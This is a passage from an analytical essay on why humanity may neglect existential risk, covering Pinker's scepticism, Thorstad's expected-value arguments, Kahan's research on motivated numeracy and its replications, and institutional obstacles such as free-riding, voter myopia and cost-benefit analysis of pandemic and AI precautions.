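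Pinker's defence works fairly well for Zencey, because the truth of Zencey's remark about seduction doesn't depend on what Zencey thinks of the climate. It doesn't work for Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher whom Pinker had listed among experts sceptical of the danger. Pinker pointed out that Russell had written "there are reasons for optimism". But as Häggström observed, the phrase introduces a list of things people could do to avert the danger, and proposing them doesn't imply that Russell doubts the danger exists. Even if Pinker misread Russell, he could still be right about AI.

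### What past survival can show

Humanity's long survival is good evidence that the risk of extinction from natural disasters is low. Our species has existed for roughly 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural disasters carried a 1% chance of extinction per century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99<sup>2000</sup>, or about two in a billion. So the natural risk is almost certainly much lower than 1% per century.

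Survival is much weaker evidence about new dangers. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. If the chance of an all-out nuclear war had been 1% every year, the world would still have had a 45% chance (0.99<sup>80</sup>) of getting this far without one. That record is enough to rule out a yearly risk of 10%, but not to distinguish 1% from 0.1%. There is no comparable record for a machine more capable than its makers.

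Torres raises the further difficulty that nobody can look back on their own extinction, an example of what philosophers call an observation selection effect. If a thousand inhabited planets had each faced an even chance of destruction last century, about 500 would be left, and historians on all of them would report that predictions of doom had always been wrong. A list of failed predictions of human extinction has the same defect, because nobody would survive to add a correct one.

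Warnings of smaller disasters are a fairer test, because people survive such disasters and can check whether the warnings were right. The record is mixed. The missile gap was a myth, but the hole in the ozone layer was real, and Pinker himself includes it among the global problems the world has dealt with. It would be odd to call the ozone warning a false alarm just because the worst never came.

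How many false alarms people should put up with depends on how much harm the precautions do. If a disaster would do 200 times as much harm as the precaution against it, the precaution is worthwhile as long as more than one warning in 200 is true. Some precautions kill a great many people, as in Pinker's example of Iraq, and the warnings that prompt them need to be much more reliable. On the other side, Häggström quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who says that humanity has usually managed technology by learning from its mistakes. Fires led to fire extinguishers and car crashes to seat belts, but this method doesn't work if a mistake leaves nobody to learn from it.

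Pinker also distrusts high estimates because nobody can rerun history and count the outcomes, so an expert's probability for an unprecedented event only reflects how confident the expert feels. Torres answers with an informal survey of experts by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which the median estimate of extinction before 2100 was 19%. That figure isn't very reliable, because people who choose to study extinction may be unusually worried about it, and superforecasters give far lower figures. But Pinker's point applies equally to his own side. He describes the exotic scenarios as having "minuscule or unknown probabilities", but an unknown probability isn't necessarily minuscule, as with Bostrom's lion in the cave.

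### Accepting the danger and declining the priority

Some of Pinker's disagreement with these writers is about values rather than probabilities. In his 2023 remarks he mocks the effective altruism movement for moving on from malaria to filling the galaxy with trillions of uploaded minds, and in his letter he says he wants progress on things like disease, war and human rights. Even if he came to believe that the chance of extinction this century was 10%, he might still think the uploaded minds didn't matter.

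Many people think, on reflection, that nobody is harmed by never being born. For them, extinction would be terrible because of what it did to the people alive at the time, and the absence of later generations would add little or nothing. But most of them also think it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but agony, so they count the misery of possible people but not their happiness, and they need to explain the difference. Philosophers have argued about this for decades without settling it, so a careful reasoner could end up on either side.

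Häggström, who worries a good deal about extinction himself, warns against assuming without reflection that it is the worst thing that could happen, because humanity might instead spread through space and cause suffering on an enormous scale. He recommends reading the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that human lives contain so much suffering that it is immoral to have children. Hardly anyone agrees with Benatar, but if he is wrong, it isn't because he misunderstands probability.

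Other people object to staking a great deal on a very small chance. In Bostrom's calculation, a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than certainly saving a million people. However many people the certain option saves, imagining a larger future population can always make the gamble worth more. One response is to ignore any probability below some limit, such as one in a million. But suppose a regulator has to decide about 5,000 chemicals, each with an independent one-in-two-million chance of poisoning a city. Under this rule, the regulator would ignore every one, although together they carry a risk of about one in 400. There is no agreed solution, and both accepting every such gamble and refusing some of them lead to odd results.

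### Thorstad's calculation

In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count fully and that expected value is the right guide. He argues that reducing existential risk may still be worth far less than its advocates say, because they forget how much risk remains afterwards.

Take the simplest case. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and each century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. The expected value of the whole future is therefore

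*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If the risk is 20% per century, this comes to 0.8*v*/0.2, or four centuries' worth of value. Suppose an effort halves the risk in this century, to 10%, but leaves it at 20% in every later century. The future is then worth 0.9*v*/0.2, or 4.5 centuries' worth, a gain of half a century. Eliminating this century's risk would gain one century, the most that reducing risk in this century alone could achieve.

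The gain doesn't depend on how high the risk was to begin with. If the risk had been 2% per century, halving it for this century would have raised the value of the future from 49 centuries to 49.5, again a gain of half a century. Pessimism about the risk doesn't make reducing it more valuable if the danger is expected to last, because a pessimist then also has to expect a short future, with less to save.

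Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> lives assumes that humanity lasts for a billion years, or ten million centuries. For even a 50% chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep the average existential risk down to about one in 14 million per century. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, with ten billion lives in each century, a project that cut this century's risk by one in 100 million would save 500 lives in expectation, compared with 100 million using Bostrom's figure. In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), Thorstad adds that such estimates also tend to assume a very large future population, which people may never choose to have.

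Extinction still matters on this calculation. Half a century of life for billions of people is an enormous benefit, and a government that could secure it at a reasonable price should do so. But the calculation does not support the claim that reducing the risk is so valuable that hardly anything else can compete.

The main reply is that the risk will be much lower if humanity gets through the next century or two. On this view humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which its technology has advanced faster than its wisdom. It may learn to govern dangerous technology, or spread to other planets so that no single disaster can reach everyone. The table gives the gain from halving this century's risk from 20% to 10%, for different levels of risk afterwards.

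| Risk in each later century | Gain |
|---|---|
| 20% | half a century |
| 1% | 10 centuries |
| 0.1% | 100 centuries |
| One in a million | 100,000 centuries |

So the reply can succeed only if the risk falls a very long way and stays there. Even a large drop, from 20% to 1%, would still leave the gain at ten centuries. Thorstad doubts there is good reason to expect much more. Settling other planets would protect people against an asteroid, but perhaps not against a hostile AI that could follow them there. Torres thinks expansion into space could itself lead to immense suffering or even annihilation.

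However, defenders of the reply don't have to be confident in it. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that the risk will fall to one in a million per century after this one. The expected gain is then at least 1% of 100,000 centuries, or 1,000 centuries, which is 2,000 times what it would be if the risk stayed at 20%. To keep the expected gain small, a sceptic has to be extremely sure that no such safe period is coming, and it is hard to justify that much confidence about the distant future. The sceptic can answer that nearly all of the 1,000 centuries comes from a possibility that is 99% likely to be false, and that a reasonable person may refuse such a bet.

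## The view that reasoning skill deepens division

Yudkowsky and Pinker both expect better reasoning to move most of the public in one direction, though they disagree about which. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies public disputes about risk, thinks that on some subjects better reasoning drives people further apart, because the most skilful reasoners are the best at defending their own group's beliefs.

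### Why a false belief can pay

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who tells his coworkers that he is anxious about the climate. They may well shun him, and an English professor in Boston who called the scientific consensus a hoax would probably fare no better. Neither opinion noticeably affects the climate, because one consumer or voter changes almost nothing, so each of them is personally better off believing what the people around them believe, whether or not it is true.

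The same goes for extinction. Suppose a voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would lower everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe by one percentage point. An accurate view of the danger then lowers the voter's own risk by one in a billion, which most people would value less than keeping a friend. But someone who counts everybody would put the expected benefit at eight lives (8 billion × 0.01 × one ten-millionth). So Kahan's argument depends on people responding mostly to what a belief does for them personally, as they surely do much of the time.

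Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered towards a conclusion that a person wants or that their group holds, and it is largely unconscious. Kahan uses the term "identity-protective cognition" for the kind that protects a person's place in a group. People notice evidence that suits their side and look for faults in the rest, and someone who understands statistics can find more convincing faults.

If Kahan is right, a person can satisfy one half of rationality without the other, because a belief can serve their aims without fitting the evidence. It may then be a mistake to blame public disputes on scientific ignorance and mental shortcuts, which is roughly how Yudkowsky explains the neglect of existential risk. Everyone would be better off if the public agreed on the facts, but no individual gains much by being the first to disagree with their group.

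### Concern about climate change

Kahan's 2012 survey compared the two explanations. A representative sample of 1,540 American adults rated the risk climate change poses to human health, safety or prosperity on a scale from 0 to 10. They also answered true-or-false questions about physics and biology, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and attempted 14 mathematical problems, including the one about the bat and the ball.

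The researchers measured values by asking how far people agreed with statements about equality and the role of government. "Hierarchical individualists" accept differences of rank and dislike collective interference with people's choices. "Egalitarian communitarians" want more equality and more collective responsibility for people's welfare. Most people fall in between.

People who knew more science and handled numbers better were slightly less worried about climate change. If people neglected the problem because they didn't understand it, this group should have been more worried. Concern had a correlation of −0.05 with science literacy and −0.09 with numeracy, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Values mattered far more. Hierarchical individualists rated the risk 3.15 out of 10 on average, and egalitarian communitarians rated it 7.4.

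The gap was also wider among people with greater science literacy and numeracy. The researchers combined the two into one score, which correlated with concern at 0.08 among egalitarian communitarians and −0.12 among hierarchical individualists. They found the same widening for nuclear power.

These relationships are weak. A correlation of −0.12 means skill accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in concern within the group, and the two groups were already far apart at low levels of skill. A single survey also can't show that learning mathematics changed anyone's mind. Numerate people may, for example, follow politics more closely and so know better what their side thinks.

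### The skin cream and the gun ban

For a better test, Kahan needed a question with a right answer. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) measured the numeracy of 1,111 American adults and showed each the results of an invented study. In one version, some patients with a rash had used a new skin cream and others had not. Participants saw only the first two columns of numbers below.

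| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

Patients who used the cream were less likely to get better than patients who didn't. This comparison uses the shares in the last column because many more people used the cream than didn't. Someone who looks only at the counts may conclude that the cream works, since far more of its users got better than got worse (223 against 75), and more people got better with it than without it (223 against 107).

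Other participants saw the same four numbers in a study of cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. The columns now counted cities where crime had gone down and cities where it had gone up. For both the cream and the ban, the researchers swapped the column headings for half the participants, so the right answer was sometimes that it had helped and sometimes that it had made things worse.

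Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. When it was about skin cream, numeracy helped people of both parties about equally, and three quarters of the most numerate tenth answered correctly. When it was about a gun ban, only 57% of that tenth did, and numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited a person's politics. In the researchers' statistical model, highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the right answer favoured their side rather than the other, compared with 25 points for less numerate people.

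A numerate conservative who sees the table with "crime went down" above the first column would at first think the ban had worked. Because he dislikes that conclusion, he would compare the shares and find that cities with the ban did worse. A numerate liberal looking at the same table would like the first impression and stop there. A less numerate conservative would dislike it just as much but couldn't see what was wrong with it.

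So numeracy helped people a good deal with reading data they liked and helped them little with unwelcome data, though it didn't make them worse at reading it. The parties moved apart because only some people became more accurate.

The crucial difference, between 45 and 25 points, had a margin of error of 16 points either way, so the true difference could have been as small as four points. A single experiment with that much uncertainty needed repeating.

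### Attempts to repeat the experiment

The results of later attempts vary, and papers count them differently. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, listed four successes, including one by Kahan and Peters themselves with 1,596 people. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, counted one success by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results. Their list omits two American studies that Connor and colleagues counted as successes.

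In their own experiment, Connor and colleagues gave each of 746 participants, most of them British, data about either a skin cream or a strict immigration policy. People read the immigration data in line with their values, but the more numerate were no more divided than the rest. The researchers had planned for 1,600 people but ran out of money, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues, was much larger. Preregistered means that researchers record their methods and predictions in advance, so they can't choose an analysis based on its results. According to Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Persson's team repeated the original experiment with 3,000 people and found no general tendency for numeracy to strengthen political bias. Stagnaro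 and colleagues classify the result as mixed.

Kahan has objected to how some researchers describe such failures. In an email to two of them, which appears in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), he complained that their study differed from his in size and in how much participants varied in numeracy and ideology. This complaint is reasonable, because a study of 300 students who are nearly all liberal and good at mathematics provides little evidence about how numeracy affects conservatives.

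Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to answer the objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. Each participant saw Kahan's numbers presented as the results of a study on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped just as much when it didn't (the two regression coefficients were 0.111 and 0.110). For gun control the pattern was even reversed, with a clear political bias among the less numerate and hardly any among the more numerate, though this comparison includes only about 470 people and could be due to chance. The overall result is much harder for Kahan to dismiss. It suggests that politics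 biases people at every level of skill, and that skill makes them more accurate without making them more biased.

Kahan may have been right that people apply effort selectively but wrong about why. Someone who sees a surprising result has a good reason to check it, whatever their politics. If a table seemed to show that smoking prevents lung cancer, a sensible reader would look for a mistake. Yu and Opfer's own experiment, with 1,000 American adults, gives this idea some support. Numeracy didn't strengthen bias when they grouped participants by party and ideology, but it did when they grouped them by their existing beliefs about guns or about skin cream. The skin cream result is hard to explain by group loyalty, since few people's friendships depend on their views about skin cream.

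However, in that experiment the more numerate participants oddly did worse than the others whenever the right answer was "decrease", even for the rash, so something besides politics and prior opinion was affecting their answers. Stagnaro and colleagues also asked about prior beliefs and didn't find that numerate people deferred more to theirs. The evidence for Yu and Opfer's version is therefore no stronger than the evidence for Kahan's.

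### Skill and belief on other subjects

In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres asked two samples of Americans, of 691 and 1,018 people, about 17 scientific claims that a separate group had judged politically divisive. They measured reasoning skill by combining a cognitive reflection test, a questionnaire about openness to contrary evidence, and a test of whether people find deep meaning in randomly generated sentences.

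If Kahan's theory held for all these subjects, skill should have pushed Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. The table gives the correlation between skill and agreement with the scientific position on five of the subjects, with the first sample's result listed before the second's.

| Belief | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming | 0.30, 0.40 | −0.04, −0.16 |
| Evolution | 0.14, 0.27 | 0.01, −0.15 |
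| Vaccine safety | 0.37, 0.46 | 0.31, 0.48 |
| Safety of genetically modified food | 0.35, 0.31 | 0.23, 0.33 |
| Safety of nuclear power | 0.05, 0.00 | 0.19, 0.00 |

On vaccines and modified food, more skilled people in both parties were closer to the scientific position. The parties moved in opposite directions only on global warming, evolution and the Big Bang, and only in the second sample. Of the 68 correlations, one for each belief in each party and sample, 40 were clearly positive, 22 were near zero and six were clearly negative.

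Kahan could reply that most of these subjects aren't really partisan, so his theory makes no prediction about them. The parties did agree more than expected. But the gender pay gap divided them about as much as evolution did, and greater skill didn't move them in opposite directions on it. The table does support his theory on global warming, which remains his best case.

Pennycook and colleagues then ran two experiments in which people rated how much they agreed with arguments for and against human-caused climate change, from 0 to 100. The researchers told half of them to view the arguments "through a political lens". Without that instruction, more reflective people had a bigger gap between their agreement with their own side's arguments and with the other side's. In the second experiment (911 people analysed), the gap was about 32 points bigger for someone who got every reflection question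 right than for someone who got none right. The instruction cut that 32-point difference to about five points.

This is the opposite of what one would expect if reflective people were polarised because they think about climate change in a partisan way. Telling them to think that way should have increased the polarisation, or at least left it unchanged. But an instruction from a researcher is very different from the fear of losing one's friends, and the instruction may have reminded reflective people to guard against bias.

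Cho, Cokely and colleagues go further in *Numeracy does not polarize climate change judgments* (2024), arguing that numeracy helps people of all outlooks because numerate people learn more about risks. *Do Numerate People Understand Controversial Risks Better?* (2022), by Cho and several of the same co-authors, describes two studies of this, one with a representative sample of 305 American adults and one with 537 people recruited online. In Cho's thesis, *Numeracy Predicts Accurate Climate Change Knowledge and Beliefs*, highly numerate people in these samples were about four times as likely as others to have accurate knowledge and beliefs about the climate, and about three times as likely to show above-average relative concern.

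Less numerate people rated cars and alcohol about as dangerous as global warming, whereas more numerate people were much more worried about warming than about everyday risks. Kahan may have found that concern fell slightly with numeracy because more numerate people give most dangers lower scores. They could then score climate change lower than less numerate people do and still rank it higher among their worries. Researchers testing whether good reasoners give existential risk more priority should therefore ask them to compare it with other problems.

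Cho's samples are too small to rule out an effect like the one in Kahan's survey. If 305 people split evenly into two value groups, a study would miss a difference of that size more than half the time. The finding that knowledge matters much more than values is also questionable, because the knowledge test asked whether experts agree about global warming. Someone who rejects global warming out of group loyalty may well deny that experts agree.

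In a more recent climate experiment, reported in *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, participants judged two fictitious studies and favoured whichever agreed with their attitudes. The more numerate were better at telling the two studies apart, but the data were inconclusive on whether numeracy changed how much people favoured their own side.

On this evidence, group loyalty biases how people read data, and Americans who are skilled at reasoning are often further apart on climate change than those who are not. It is much more doubtful that the skill itself drives them apart.

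### Risks without a party label

Kahan claims that people reason this way only about some questions. He and his co-authors write that very few factual questions become symbols of group identity. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, or over the radiation from mobile phones. On such questions, he expects a better understanding of science to lead people to more accurate beliefs, much as Yudkowsky would hope. Even so, greater reasoning skill could either raise or lower concern about a speculative risk.

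In October 2025, a survey by Clearer Thinking, which makes online tools for better reasoning, found no political divide in overall concern about AI. AI risk was not yet a partisan issue in the way that climate change is, though the survey can't show whether that changed in 2026.

The absence of a divide is slightly surprising on Kahan's account. He thinks hierarchical individualists play down environmental dangers because taking them seriously would justify restrictions on business, which would include restrictions on AI companies. But his value groups are not the same as parties. The average hierarchical individualist in his 2012 survey was an independent who leaned Republican, so comparing Democrats with Republicans could miss a division over values. People can also agree that AI is dangerous but split along party lines over what the government should do about it.

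A risk can become partisan within months. A team led by Brittany Shoots-Reinhard at Ohio State University surveyed 1,267 Americans about the coronavirus in five waves from February to July 2020. The researchers mainly expected to track how people react to a new threat. They thought politics might play some part, but Shoots-Reinhard said they had no idea how huge the effects of ideology would become. PsyPost's *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability* reports that people who did better on tests of numeracy and vocabulary were more polarised. As with Kahan's survey, it is difficult to separate the effect of skill from that of attention to politics, but a pandemic is much closer to existential risk than gun control is.

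In Kahan's climate survey, greater reasoning skill was associated with slightly more worry in one group and slightly less in the other, and these differences largely cancelled out. If views on AI followed the same pattern, more reasoning skill might do little to raise the public's average concern.

The argument about what people personally risk by disagreeing with their group also applies to groups much smaller than a political party. An engineer whose colleagues all think that talk of extinction is silly has a reason to agree with them, and so does a researcher whose friends all expect AI to kill everyone. Both may be excellent at finding flaws in the other side's arguments. A poll that sorts people into Democrats and Republicans would probably not show this division.

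## The view that institutions are the obstacle

People who see institutions as the obstacle expect governments and companies to do too little about extinction, even if Democrats and Republicans, and engineers and their colleagues, all came to agree that it is a serious danger. They argue that the officials and executives who would have to pay for protection gain little by providing it.

### Why countries and companies leave the cost to others

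The economist and government minister Andrew Leigh describes human survival as a global public good in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture. A public good benefits people whether or not they have paid for it, as a lighthouse helps every passing ship. If one country makes its laboratories safer, every other country is safer too.

In a hypothetical example, two equally rich countries, Northland and Southland, can each spend $60 billion on a programme to catch dangerous new viruses early. Each programme is worth $40 billion to the country that runs it and another $40 billion to its neighbour. The table gives each country's net gain in billions of dollars, with Northland's first.

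| | Southland pays | Southland doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Northland pays | 20, 20 | −20, 40 |
| Northland doesn't pay | 40, −20 | 0, 0 |

Northland is $20 billion better off if it doesn't pay, whatever Southland does. The same is true for Southland, so neither pays and both gain nothing, although each could have gained $20 billion. Neither government has made a mistake about viruses or probabilities. If each cares only about its own citizens, better reasoning will make it more certain that it should leave the cost to the other.

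But greater concern could change the result. If people in both countries came to value each programme at $70 billion, either government would gain by paying alone. Concern has to rise much further when many countries share the danger. With 100 equal countries, a $60 billion programme is worth its cost to them collectively once each values it at more than $0.6 billion, but no country will pay for it alone until it values the programme at $60 billion.

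The two governments could also sign a treaty in which each agrees to pay if the other does. That works if each can check that the other has kept its promise, which is easier with missile silos than with experiments inside a virus laboratory.

Companies have a similar problem. Leigh divides innovation into dangerous capability and the capacity to defend against it. A company that builds a more capable AI system can sell it, while much of the benefit from its safety research goes to rivals and the public. A company also can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $10 billion takes a risk that causes $1 trillion of damage, other people bear 99% of the loss.

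Competition adds a further difficulty, which Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, call a winner's curse. For example, five companies might each be able to release the same dangerous system, and each would do so if it put the risk of catastrophe below 1%. Their estimates are 0.5%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5.5%. Even if the average of 3% is correct, the company with the 0.5% estimate releases the system. It therefore isn't enough for companies to judge the risk correctly on average, because the most optimistic company decides for everybody.

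### What voters reward

Elected officials have only a few years to show results. Suppose a programme lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. Its cost would appear in every budget, but it would prevent a catastrophe in only about one four-year term out of 2,500, and even the president who served that term would never know it had.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied how American voters respond to government spending on natural disasters. They compared federal disaster spending in each county with the county's vote in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The money went either to relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, or to preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief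 and $195 million on preparedness.

Preparedness spending was by far the better value. Increasing it by 1% over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%, or $49.4 million, which is just over $7 saved for each dollar spent. Flood defences last for years, and when Healy and Malhotra included the later savings, allowing for wear and interest, the total rose to about $15 per dollar.

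Voters rewarded relief spending, but preparedness spending won no detectable votes. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Presidents seem to have responded accordingly. Excluding firefighting grants, which were mostly about terrorism, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief before the 1988 election and one cent before the 2004 election.

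Despite the paper's title, short-sightedness may not be the reason. Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief spending only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for shared benefits such as clearing debris. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to prevent extinction, because governments can't pay individuals relief for a catastrophe that didn't happen. Healy and Malhotra also tested short-sightedness by looking only at spending in the year before each election, and found much the same effects. This shows that voters don't care much more about recent spending, but not how much they value benefits far in the future.

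There are other reasons for caution. The study wasn't an experiment, and presidents sent more relief to counties that already supported them, although the researchers controlled for each county's previous vote. Excluding firefighting grants, preparedness spending was also less than $2 per person over three years in every election cycle, so many voters can't have noticed it. Larger projects did no better at winning votes, but a programme big enough to deal with engineered pandemics would be far larger still.

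Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study suggesting that people oppose this spending because they lack information or have misconceptions about its advantages over disaster relief, not because they lack personal experience of disasters. If that is right, the institutional view only partly conflicts with Yudkowsky's. Politicians neglect preparedness because voters don't reward it, but voters might reward it if they understood it better.

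But voters gain little by finding out because, as Leigh and Kahan both argue, one person changes almost nothing. A perfectly sensible voter may therefore know a lot about mortgages and nothing about engineered viruses.

### How an issue reaches the agenda

Public opinion affects policy mainly when an issue is salient, meaning that people have it in mind when they vote, speak or act. A person may tell a pollster that extinction matters enormously and not think about it again for a year. Healy and Malhotra cite Berry and Howell's research on school board elections, which found that voters punished board members for falling test scores only when the media had made education prominent. Parents presumably still cared about their children's schools when education got less coverage. Research in India found that politicians responded more vigorously to crises where the media were more active.

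The political scientist John Kingdon gave an influential account of how issues get this far in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people in and around the US government. He described three "streams" that run largely independently. In the first, people come to recognise a problem, often after a disaster or a change in a well-known statistic. In the second, specialists work out proposals, sometimes for years before anybody important takes an interest. The third is politics, which includes elections, changes of government and shifts in the national mood. A major change becomes likely when all three come together, and the opportunity is usually brief. Kingdon called the people who wait for such a moment with a proposal ready "policy entrepreneurs".

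Governments can fail to act on a problem even when they recognise it and have a proposal ready. After COVID-19, policymakers in Washington knew that pandemics happen, and specialists had plenty of ideas for preventing the next one. Shulman and Thornley note that President Biden's Build Back Better bill originally contained $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention. Congress dropped the money when the bill became the Inflation Reduction Act.

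On Kingdon's account, a public that worried a little more about extinction every year might achieve less than one that worried a great deal for six months while a good bill was before Congress. But the account explains past laws better than it predicts new ones, because once a law has passed, a historian can nearly always find a political opening that preceded it.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

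Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University who has worked on environmental policy in the White House, thinks that institutions that cope reasonably well with more familiar risks fail to handle rare, extreme ones. He calls this the "tragedy of the uncommons", after the "tragedy of the commons", in which people who share a resource, such as a fishery, ruin it because each gains by taking a little more.

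In a 2005 review of books by Jared Diamond and Richard Posner, Wiener argues that societies often avoid the tragedy of the commons. When fish become scarce, the price rises and fishermen notice smaller catches, so there is time to agree on quotas. Governments have managed this even on a global scale, in the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A newly engineered virus might give no such warning, and there might be no chance to correct a failed response.

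The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of one of Wiener's lectures, lists three causes of neglect. Two are biases also in Yudkowsky's chapter: people overlook dangers they can't remember (the "unavailability heuristic") and feel little about huge numbers of deaths ("mass numbing"). The third, "underdeterrence", is institutional. The threat of a lawsuit or a lost election normally makes companies and governments more careful, but nobody will be able to sue or vote after an extinction. Wiener's explanation combines two of the rival views, and he doesn't say how much of the neglect each cause accounts for.

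He also suggests that although the public often worries more than experts do about dangers it has experienced, experts worry more about rare ones. But in his own review he mentions research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others in which people sometimes exaggerated rare and dreaded risks and neglected routine ones.

If experts do worry more, the public might still have a rational reason to ignore them. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022) models people who all contribute to a shared harm, such as pollution, and who hear a forecast from an expert that they can't verify. Each contributor cares mostly about their own welfare, but the expert cares about everyone's, so the expert wants them to cut back more than suits them and has a motive to exaggerate. The contributors know this and discount the warning, even when it is true. In the model, no information gets through if there are many contributors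 or if the damage is mild. Warnings about extinction might still get through, because the damage is as severe as possible and the people who need to listen may be a few governments or companies.

Wiener wants more precaution but warns that precautions can be dangerous too. An attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into several pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth. He thinks it would be odd to take one unlikely catastrophe seriously and ignore another that the remedy could cause.

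### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends

Shulman and Thornley argue that voters do not need to care more about future generations for governments to stop neglecting extinction. They apply the method that American agencies already use to judge road safety and pollution rules, and count only the benefits to Americans.

The method starts from what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, and $7 million was the bottom of its range.

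Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85% per decade. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

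They then propose a set of precautions, including vaccine research, a network to look for new pathogens in wastewater, and work on AI safety. They expect these precautions to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Even discounted for ten years at 7% a year, the highest rate the government recommends, the benefit is worth $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive.

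Thorstad's objection doesn't apply here, because the calculation doesn't depend on a long future. The calculation also casts doubt on free-riding as an explanation of American neglect, because the United States is so large that it would gain from these precautions even if every other country refused to contribute. But a precaution that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by the same 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone, at least on these cautious figures, though worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

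The weakest figure is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley defend only as a minimum that their proposals would plausibly exceed. The programme breaks even at about 0.06 points, or one thirtieth of the total risk as they estimate it. But someone who thinks the total risk is a tenth as large would need the same programme to remove a third of it, which is much harder to believe. With the Department's main figure for the value of a life and a 3% discount rate, that share falls to about 13%. AI also accounts for more than half of the estimated risk but receives at most $10 billion of the money, while most of the rest goes to pandemics, so a single total can't show whether each part is worth its cost.

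Their second argument for the pandemic spending doesn't rely on speculative risks, so a reader who agrees with Pinker about exotic dangers could accept it. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If pandemics that bad happen about once a century, the yearly risk is 1%, and cutting it to 0.8% is worth 0.002 × $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year. Their pandemic measures would cost less than that.

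The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its national income to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of national income a year on the risks of AI is worthwhile, even if future generations are given no weight. The COVID-19 comparison is still consistent with Healy and Malhotra's work, because Americans made that sacrifice after the disaster had begun.

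So people might need new beliefs even if their values can stay the same. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is negligible has no reason to support the programme. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that people find the danger hard to appreciate and that politicians have little incentive to raise it. Campaigning for a safer world is also a heavy burden on the campaigner, while the benefits go to everyone. Shulman and Thornley think a fairly small number of committed people could overcome these obstacles by making the risk prominent and getting the precautions onto the agenda.

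### Who should decide

Cremer and Kemp are uneasy about small groups of committed people. They observe that researchers on existential risk are concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, that some now advise governments, and that billionaires fund much of their work. Most of humanity doesn't share this group's values, and its members are choosing which risks everybody else should run.

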